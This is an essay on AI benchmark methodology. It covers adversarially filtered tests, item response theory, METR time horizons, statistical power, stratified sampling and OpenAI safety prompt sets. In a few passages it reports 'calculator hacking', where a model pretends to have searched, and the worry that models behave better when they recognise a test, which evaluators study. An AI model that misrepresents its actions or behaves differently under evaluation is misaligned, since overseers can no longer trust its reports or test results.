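The best-known test built from models' failures is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe how they made it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Experts submitted questions, and several leading models tried each one. A question went forward only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 passing questions, which two rounds of expert review reduced to the final 2,500.

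The organisers say that the low scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, are partly by design. They attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Any set of questions chosen because models fail them will produce low scores, so these scores can't show how far the models of that time were from expert level. Later gains are more informative. GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3% on questions that nobody had chosen to suit or defeat it, although its developers had access to them.

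The procedure also rewarded faulty questions. A question submitted with a wrong answer passed the difficulty check almost automatically, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. That left human reviewers to catch the errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

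FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had answers that conflict with published research. Scale AI later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. These audits used different methods and covered different subjects, but even the lowest error rate was about one question in six.

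In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not settle them. Some corrections concern only the explanation accompanying an answer, so not all of the corrected questions had wrong answer keys.

On questions with corrected wording or answers, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points, to about half right. On the full exam, scores rose by 7 to 10 points. For comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by less than 6 points on the original exam. The corrections hardly changed the overall order of the models, but on the corrected questions alone GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

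Some of this gain may be artificial. Zhai and colleagues used repeated answers from leading models as part of the evidence about which questions were faulty. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes deferred to a confident model, the corrected answer key would favour models in general. This concern does not apply to FutureHouse's audit, which compared the answers with published research.

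### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the opposite kind of failure. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 321 starting questions. Each of five models tried every starting question four times, and at least one answer to each question had to be wrong. The researchers also wrote slightly changed variants of every starting question, and at least one of seven models had to fail each variant.

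The First Exam kept a question if at least one of 20 answers was wrong. This rule is much looser than the Last Exam's, which kept a question only if the models could not solve it. A question that all five models answer correctly 99% of the time would pass the First Exam's filter about 18% of the time.

The loose rule still brought in many faulty questions. The team had 315 complete families, each consisting of a starting question and its variants, and kept the 251 in which at least three of four people solved the starting question. An audit then removed 115 of those because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, variants that changed the task or problems with the automatic grading, leaving 136 families of four questions in the final test. After this cleaning, a check of the models' remaining wrong answers flagged only 3% as possibly right.

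The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also report a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Despite the gap between the two scores, the best model's answers rarely vary. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of wrong answers were spread at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated. It was wrong almost every time on about 2% of the questions, and its answers varied on fewer than 1%. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave mixed results on at least 31%. On the same test, Astra therefore has a few consistent failures while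 Flash-Lite has many undecided cases, so an intervention that only made answers more consistent could help Flash-Lite far more.

The strict score also enlarges differences near the ceiling. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason longer raised its single-try accuracy from 90.9% to 95.6% and its strict score from 63.1% to 80.5%. The strict score is more useful to someone who needs an unbroken run of correct answers, but both scores describe the same intervention. Nearly all of the benefit was in text and symbolic tasks. The strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images.

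Sixteen of the 18 models in the results avoided the own-vote penalty because they came out after the questions were finished, but related models did vote. The seven-model panel included three Gemini models, three Claude models and one GPT model, and GPT models took three of the top four places. Li's results suggest that this imbalance could have helped the GPT models slightly. A family effect of the size Li measured would be far too small to explain the 6.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a single try, but the First Exam uses a different rule, and nobody has measured the effect there.

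The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers discarded questions that no model on the panel missed. *HumanVQA* (2026), which did not apply this filter, classed 518 image questions as easy because at least 85% of the people who tried them were right. All eleven strong models in the study answered 261 of these correctly, and only two were missed by nine or more models.

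The First Exam also cannot show that models are less reliable than people. Single human answers to the starting questions were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores on the full test. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of the same four people answered correctly. Before this selection and the later audit, human accuracy was 80.3%. The volunteers did not answer four versions of a question four times each, so there are no human results to compare with the models' strict scores.

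## Which cases are most informative, and how many are needed?

Using earlier models' results to discard questions can bias a test, but those results also help show how hard each question is. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, places test-takers and questions on a single scale. An evaluator can then pick the questions that are most informative about a particular model.

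### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In a version often applied to language models, each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. Discrimination controls how steeply *p* rises with ability. A model one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 88% of the time if *a* is 2, but only 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5.

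One answer to an item provides this much information about the model's ability:

information = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With equal discrimination, an item at 50% provides about 25 times as much information as one at 99%, because information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the same factor that makes undecided items move most under a small push. An evaluator would therefore need about 2,500 items at 99% to get as much information as 100 items at 50% provide.

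An item's discrimination (*a*) can affect how informative it is more than how evenly the model is split on it. An item with *a* = 2 that the model solves 90% of the time provides 0.36 units of information, while an item with *a* = 1 that it solves half the time provides 0.25.

### Choosing items one at a time

An adaptive test uses these formulas in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability.
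2. Choose the unused item that provides most information at that ability.
3. Run the model on the item and score the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

The evaluator needs *a* and *b* for every item beforehand, and estimates them from other models' results. This step is the *calibration*.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated six benchmarks on results from 102 models, then tested each of six other models at 61 to 94 points during its training. They judged each method by how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table shows how many places the predictions were off on average.

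| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Scoring by ability accounts for more of the improvement than choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, adaptive choice barely improves the predictions, but scores fluctuated about half as much from one point in training to the next as they did with random items. Steadier scores help when comparing two versions of a model, because a fluctuation between them can be mistaken for an effect.

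Adaptive tests also avoided faulty questions. On MMLU, random sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones, while adaptive sets contained 0.01. This is because strong models do little better than weak ones on many mislabelled questions, which gives those questions low discrimination. Selecting the questions a model fails has the opposite effect and gathers faulty ones, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed.

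The method works less well for a model stronger than every model used in the calibration. Items that no calibration model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot distinguish hard items from nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly.

### Six questions instead of 5,694

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applies the same procedure to six safety benchmarks. The study repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those ten. The target was a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

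| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in the adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

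The adaptive test cut the number of items needed by 80% to 99.9% where it reached the target. But randomly chosen items did just as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test fell short even with 3,000.

A correlation of 0.90 is also too low a standard for testing an intervention. If a short test of ten models swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, it gets the order wrong in five of the nine neighbouring pairs, but its correlation with the true ranking is still 0.94. A baseline model and a modified copy of it will often be neighbours in such a ranking, so a six-item test could easily get their order wrong.

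The study also reports that ability scores separate models near the ceiling. On the Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of items safely, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the scale. On 1,000 items, safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and one failure. Those counts already distinguish the two models clearly, and their log-odds differ by 3.8. When two models have one and three failures, the ability scale makes the gap look larger without adding evidence that it is real.

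An adaptive test may also give the baseline and modified models different items, which rules out comparing them item by item. For interventions, a fixed subset is usually better. The same study built such subsets from the calibration results and reports needing 80% to 99.8% fewer items, again excluding the two benchmarks where random items did as well or better.

Calibration also takes computation. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to graded scores, such as ratings of a summary, and kept testing only those models whose order was still uncertain. They used 2% of the items, and the method's confident predictions about which of two models was better were right 99% of the time. But calibration had required running many models on every item, and the method saved more computation than calibration had used only after about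 70 further model evaluations. A team with one baseline model and three candidate interventions would use more computation with this method than without it, unless somebody else had already calibrated the items.

### Is one ability enough?

The formula for *p* contains a single ability, so a model with more of it must have a higher chance of success on every item. If all items have the same discrimination, the items must also rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. Under these assumptions, an intervention either helps on every item or hurts on every item. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 does not fit this pattern, because it brought net gains in law and net losses in physics.

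*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far real results depart from the assumption, using 1,348 models and the 5,761 items of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The paper gave each model and each item a position on a map and lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by the distance between them, so a model can be unusually good at some items without being better overall.

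Two of the models, one Phi and one DeepSeek, gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Two models of equal ability will often differ by chance on items that each has about a 50% chance of getting right, so this count is consistent with the single-ability model. The differences by topic are harder to attribute to chance. Phi scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives and DeepSeek 56%, while on geometric shapes Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. An adaptive test that happened to draw on one of these topics would favour one model for reasons unrelated to overall ability.

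The clearest violation is in 250 yes-or-no puzzles. One model got all 122 puzzles whose answer was "yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "no" wrong. Another did the opposite. The first probably always answered "yes" and the second always "no", so the order of difficulty for one was the reverse of the other's. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such leanings toward one answer from the scores, the typical model moved 61 places in the ranking of 1,348. Phi fell from 396th to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

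A single ability score per model can still summarize one benchmark adequately. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they gave each model several. A single score is less likely to work for safety, since a model may reliably refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. An evaluator who selects items by this method should therefore check an intervention's effect separately by topic and by correct answer, at least once, before relying on the total.

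### The task length at which a model succeeds half the time

Some tests grade their items by difficulty and report the point at which the model's success rate crosses 50%. The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, so the horizon refers to that human time, not to how long the AI system works.

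METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. About 230 tasks, mostly in software, range from one second to more than 20 hours of human time, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula of item response theory with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty, except that the steepness belongs to the model and not to the item. Human times replace the calibration on other models.

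If the logarithm is to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6. At that value, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. An intervention that added 1 to the log-odds of every task would multiply the horizon by about 3.2, however good the model already was. Such a test therefore has no ceiling until the model's horizon exceeds the longest tasks in the test.

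Models have been outgrowing the task suites used to test them. METR considered time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until this autumn. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The update also includes open-ended work, where success is harder to define. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.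 With no successes, there is no 50% point to report, and an intervention would have to be very strong to show any effect.

A model can succeed on half the tasks of a given length but be undecided on only some of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who selected tasks near the horizon would therefore find GPT-5 undecided on only about one in three.

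The horizon also depends on tasks far from the 50% point. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. An intervention that only removed careless mistakes on short tasks could therefore appear to make the model worse.

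The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relation between the two from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A comparison between a baseline model and a modified copy on the same tasks is probably similarly stable, because an error in the human times affects both horizons.

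For other subjects, METR treats the link between task length and success as too weak for a horizon to be meaningful if β is below 0.25 for more than half the models. At β = 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.28. The same rule would also suit a safety test that grades requests by difficulty.

### How many items does a comparison need?

Suppose that the baseline model and the modified one each answer every item once. Items that only one of them gets right are *discordant*. Let ψ be the share of discordant items and Δ the net change in accuracy. On each item the difference between the two is +1, −1 or 0, with an average of Δ and a variance of ψ − Δ². With *n* items,

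standard error of the change = √((ψ − Δ²)/*n*)

An experiment's *power* is the chance that it finds a statistically significant result when the effect is real. By convention researchers aim for 80%, which requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 7.85(ψ − Δ²)/Δ²

| Test set | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Δ | ψ | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
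| Mostly settled items | 3% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | about 780 |
| Undecided items | 35% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.50 | about 90 |

The figures for undecided items apply when an intervention raises the solve rate on each item from 50% to 70%. Half of the items are discordant, many by chance, but the effect is ten times as large and is squared in the formula. In general, with a small constant push in log-odds, Δ and the chance disagreement ψ are both proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so the number of items needed is inversely proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). For a push of 1, the formula gives about 66 items at a baseline solve rate of 50% and about 2,700 at 99%.

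This advantage depends on the effect being larger on undecided items. If an intervention changes results on them by only 2 points, they are a very poor choice, because so many are discordant that the evaluator needs nearly 10,000 undecided items.

Many published comparisons have too few items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest improvement that popular language benchmarks could detect with 80% power. On SST-2, a film-review test of 1,821 items where the best model already scored 97.2%, the smallest detectable improvement was about 1.0 point, but the average improvement researchers claimed was 0.57 points.

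Small tests exaggerate the effects they detect. With 200 items instead of 780, the comparison in the first row of the table would have a power of roughly 30%, and a measured gain would have to be at least about 2.8 points to be significant. The true gain is 2 points, so every significant gain would overstate it by at least 38%.

### A sign that depends on the subset

In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) audited methods for answering questions about long videos. A model can look at only a few frames (eight here), and researchers have proposed many ways to choose them. On all 900 long-video questions in the Video-MME benchmark, Lin's own method scored 1.2 points higher than choosing evenly spaced frames (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +4.1).

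Lin had developed the method on the first 200 questions, where the gain was 3.5 points. To see how the result would vary with other subsets, Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from the recorded answers. The method did worse than evenly spaced frames in 35.8% of the draws, and the middle 95% of results spanned about 10.5 points. Only 2.8% of the draws gave a statistically significant result.

These reversals show that 200 questions were too few to show whether the method helps. They do not prove that it is useless, because an effect close to zero often changes sign in small samples. In the original subset, 37 questions were discordant, 22 in favour of the new method and 15 against. By Lin's calculation, such a test can reliably detect only a gain of 8.5 points or more, while studies in this field usually report gains of 1 to 5. By the formula above, detecting a gain of 1.2 points would take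 about 10,000 questions at the same share of discordant ones.

The audit also found that one intervention had been only partly applied. Lin had reported a significant gain of 4.7 points, pooled over three sets of 200 questions, from choosing frames and adding a transcript of the soundtrack to the prompt. Two of the three sets had no transcripts, and the software had added nothing to their prompts, without warning. When Lin put real transcripts in the same place in the prompt, accuracy on those two sets fell by 10 and 13 points. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by reading a few of the prompts, but not by testing more items.

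### The cost of finding undecided items

A test on 90 undecided items uses far fewer items than a test without selection, but the evaluator has to screen many more to find those 90. Suppose that one item in ten is undecided and that the rest never change. If an intervention raises the undecided items from 50% to 70%, the whole set rises by 2 points, with 5% of items discordant, and the formula gives about 970 items for a test without selection. The evaluator would have to screen about 900 items to collect 90 undecided ones.

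| Design | Screening runs | Runs to test one intervention | Total for one | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 970 unselected items | 0 | 1,940 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| 90 undecided items, eight screening runs each | 7,200 | 180 | 7,380 | 8,100 |

For a single intervention, selecting undecided items takes almost four times as much compute as testing everything. Selection takes less compute overall only from the fifth intervention on the same baseline model. The table also makes selection look better than it is, because screening with eight runs lets in some items that are not undecided, and these dilute the effect. Xu and colleagues generated about 88,000 solutions to find which of 10,999 problems fell in their band.

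Screening each item with fewer runs can reduce the total number of runs. With three runs, an evenly split item gives mixed results 75% of the time, so finding 90 of them means screening about 1,200 items with 3,600 runs, half as many runs as before. If the settled items have a solve rate of 99%, about 30 of them will also give mixed results and enter the test. For multiple-choice questions with short answers, reading the model's probabilities for the options takes even less compute.

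Difficulty estimates can narrow the search for undecided items before any sampling. If a third of the items near a model's predicted 50% point are undecided, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the evaluator has to screen only about 270 items instead of 900. At eight runs per item, screening then takes 2,160 runs. Selecting undecided items requires fewer runs overall than not selecting once a second intervention is tested.

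Screening saves effort only while the baseline model stays the same. If a team adopts an intervention that raises the model's rate on undecided items from 50% to 90%, the improved model becomes the new baseline and is no longer undecided on most of those items. The team then has to screen again, perhaps before it has tested enough interventions to save as much effort as the first screening took.

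## What does a result on selected cases say about ordinary use?

A test on 90 items where the unmodified model is undecided can show that an intervention works on those items. A chatbot operator usually wants to know what the intervention would do across all requests, which depends on how many requests the test left out and how the intervention affects them.

Let *W* be the share of the target population that the evaluator excluded. Li gives an identity that holds for any score averaged over items:

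target effect = (1 − *W*) × effect on kept items + *W* × effect on excluded items

This is the earlier formula for combining strata, with only two strata, one of which nobody has tested. Setting the target effect to zero shows how large a loss on the excluded items would cancel the gain on the kept ones:

break-even loss = gain on kept items × (1 − *W*) / *W*

In the example of 1,000 requests, an evaluator who tests only the 50 undecided ones finds a gain of 23.1 points. A loss of about 1.2 points (23.1 × 0.05/0.95) on the other 950 would cancel that gain. If the intervention lowers the rate of proper responses on those 950 from 99% to 97.8%, it causes about as many improper responses as it prevents, between 11 and 12 of each.

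| Share excluded | Loss on excluded items that cancels a 23.1-point gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92 points |
| 50% | 23.1 points |
| 80% | 5.8 points |
| 95% | 1.2 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points |

A loss of 1.2 points is easy to miss. An evaluator would need about 1,700 settled requests, each run once with each version of the model, for an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the formula for comparing two versions. On 300 settled requests, the expected number of failures would rise only from three to between six and seven.

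Li also calculated *W* for widely used benchmarks in other fields, such as product recommendation and document search. Seven of the ten benchmarks Li audited had enough public data for the calculation. The builders of those seven had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the cases, and more than half in all but one.

Li measured how the exclusion changed results on one of these benchmarks, WN18RR, which tests whether models can complete facts about the relations between word meanings. For each question, a model ranks many candidate answers, but the benchmark leaves out 63% of them on average. On the remaining candidates, the model DistMult beat another model, ConvE, by 0.0057 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li restored the missing candidates, ConvE led by 0.0104.

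This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It didn't appear under another common way of scoring the rankings, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the restored word meanings to match the others' frequency in the training data. The benchmark also leaves out candidate answers instead of whole questions, which adds a term to the identity. So the case shows that excluded material can reverse a comparison, but gives little reason to expect that it usually will.

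### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

Survey researchers often correct an uneven sample with weights. A request that had a one in ten chance of entering the test counts ten times, because it represents ten similar requests. The weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection, so a request with no chance of selection has no usable weight. An evaluator could reweight the 50 undecided requests to match the topics, lengths and languages of ordinary traffic, but the sample would still include no requests on which the model is decided.

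The evaluator could instead assume how the intervention affects the untested requests. If the intervention shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every request, a gain of 23.1 points on the undecided requests would imply a gain of 0.6 points on the settled ones. But this is a guess, and the real effect on the untested requests could even be in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues' safety training, for example, helped against attacks but made the model worse at handling harmless requests.

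The remedy is to sample every group of requests at a known rate, with more tests in the groups where the evaluator wants more detail. For example, a team might have a log of 100,000 requests. It sorts them into groups using a quick screening of the baseline model, picks a total of 3,000 at random from within the groups, and runs each selected request once with each version of the model.

| Group | Requests in log | Tested | Each test stands for | Proper before | Proper after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
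|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually proper | 94,000 | 2,000 | 47 | 99.0% | 98.2% | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Mixed | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 73% | +23 | +1.0 |
| Usually improper | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 3% | 7% | +4 | +0.9 |

The estimate for the whole log weights each change by the size of its group:

0.94 × (−0.8) + 0.05 × 23 + 0.01 × 4 ≈ +0.44 points

For the 100,000 requests, this means 1,190 more proper responses in the two smaller groups and 752 fewer in the large one. A team that averaged over its 3,000 tests without applying the weights would report a gain of 4 points, nine times the actual gain.

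If the requests within each group have similar solve rates, the standard error of the overall estimate is about 0.38 points. The 95% interval then runs from −0.3 to +1.2 points, so the team can't tell whether the intervention helps overall. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the settled requests, even though they received two-thirds of the tests. To find out, the team should test more requests that the model nearly always handles properly, although it would test fewer of them to study undecided cases.

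A plain random sample of 3,000 requests would estimate the overall effect almost as well, with a standard error of 0.42 points. But it would contain only about 150 mixed requests and 30 that the model usually gets wrong, too few to estimate the effect in either group precisely.

The overall estimate is still right on average if the screening puts some undecided requests in the "usually proper" group, because the team knows how many requests each group contained and how many it tested. Sorting mistakes only make the estimate less precise and blur the differences between groups. However, the team has to measure the baseline model again after screening, or regression to the mean will distort the estimated changes.

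### OpenAI's two sets of prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports separate results for challenging and representative prompts. As in the later GPT-5.6 card, the challenging prompts are a hard subset built from existing models' failures, and the representative prompts are ordinary past conversations for which the new model writes a new final reply.

GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's policy in 17.8% of its responses to the challenging prompts about harassment. On representative prompts, the estimate was 0.056% of conversation turns, about 320 times lower. OpenAI warns that the error rates on the challenging set "are not representative of average production traffic".

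The two figures also give a rough idea of how rare such prompts are. Even if every harassment violation in ordinary traffic came from conversations like the challenging ones, and GPT-5.5 failed on them equally often, those conversations would make up only about 0.3% of turns (0.056 divided by 17.8). An intervention that halved the failures on those conversations would not reduce total violations if it caused about three extra violations in every 10,000 other turns.

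Representative estimates can also mislead when the estimation method changes. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 in the April card. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI had changed its method in the meantime. When it applied the new method to both models, it expected about the same overall level of violations from each.

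### Do challenging prompts predict the direction of change?

A set of hard prompts might exaggerate how often a model fails but still correctly show whether a new model is better than the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tracked nine categories of disallowed content through three successive model updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For each of the 27 resulting comparisons, they checked whether the rate of violations in real use had moved in the direction that each set of prompts predicted.

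| Comparisons | Challenging prompts right | Representative prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 16 | 20 |
| 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 7 | 12 |

Seven correct predictions out of 13 is about what a coin toss would achieve. However, three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. OpenAI had built the set to avoid such a ceiling. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, the two methods disagreed only eight times. The representative prompts were right in six of those, but eight disagreements are too few to establish a reliable advantage.

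Individual comparisons show how loosely the two kinds of result can fit together:

| Update and category | Failures on challenging prompts | Violations per 100,000 turns in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |

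In the first row, the two measures agree. In the second, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell to zero, while the rate in real use fell by only about 14%. In the last two rows, one rose while the other fell. Some of these differences may be noise, and users' requests may also have changed between models.

Predictions from representative prompts were sometimes wrong too. For sexual content in GPT-5.2, they also got the direction of change wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and overall their forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Among the 11 rates that changed a lot, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 8. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases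 per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to the choice of conversations.

The GPT-5.6 card contains another discrepancy of this kind. On challenging prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5, with 94.8% of responses within policy compared with 94.4%. But from simulated ordinary use, OpenAI forecast that such violations would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI published both results, so readers could see a possible deterioration that the challenging prompts did not reveal.

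Later publications make this comparison harder. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 reports disallowed content on challenging prompts, but that part of the card gives no matching estimate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI instead used simulated traffic to study misbehaviour in its own staff's coding tasks. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on challenging prompts.

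### The same request in a different setting

The identity for excluded items also holds only if a model treats a request in a test as it would in ordinary use. Weights cannot correct for a difference between the two settings. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify recorded sessions as tests or real use. It classed 99% to 100% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an evaluator could sample every stratum at the right rate and still underestimate how often the model fails in use.

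A model's behavior in ordinary use also depends on the software and instructions around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical services that run the same model. One gives users the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, and the other makes the model ask about the patient's history and current medicines before answering. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

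They also tried four sets of instructions on three leading models, in 180 conversations in total. Instructions meant to help users check the model's answers raised one model's score on that quality to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. An added instruction that works on one model's undecided cases therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it with another model.

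### When rare cases deserve more weight

Ordinary traffic is the wrong target population for some questions. An attacker, for example, keeps rewording one request until the model complies, and so spends most of the time on requests that the model refuses only sometimes or never. The 95% of cases that the selection excludes therefore hardly matter to an attacker.

The benefit of the intervention may still be modest. If the model refuses a harmful request half the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs two attempts on average to succeed. Raising the refusal rate to 73.1% increases that average to 3.7. If the refusal rate on another harmful request fell from 99% to 97.8%, the average would drop from 100 attempts to 45. Concern about attackers is therefore a reason to also test requests to which the model almost always responds the same way.

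Errors on rare cases may also do more harm. If an improper response to one of the 50 undecided requests does ten times as much harm as one to any of the other 950, the break-even loss rises from 1.2 points to about 12. An evaluator who makes this argument should state the factor of ten, because the conclusion depends on it. The factor could also be less than one, since a model may be undecided on some requests because little depends on the answer.

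Some failures are too rare for a representative sample to catch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the limit of its method as about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses tests aimed at rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in the estimate for the log of 100,000 requests.

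### When a gain on hard cases is not an improvement

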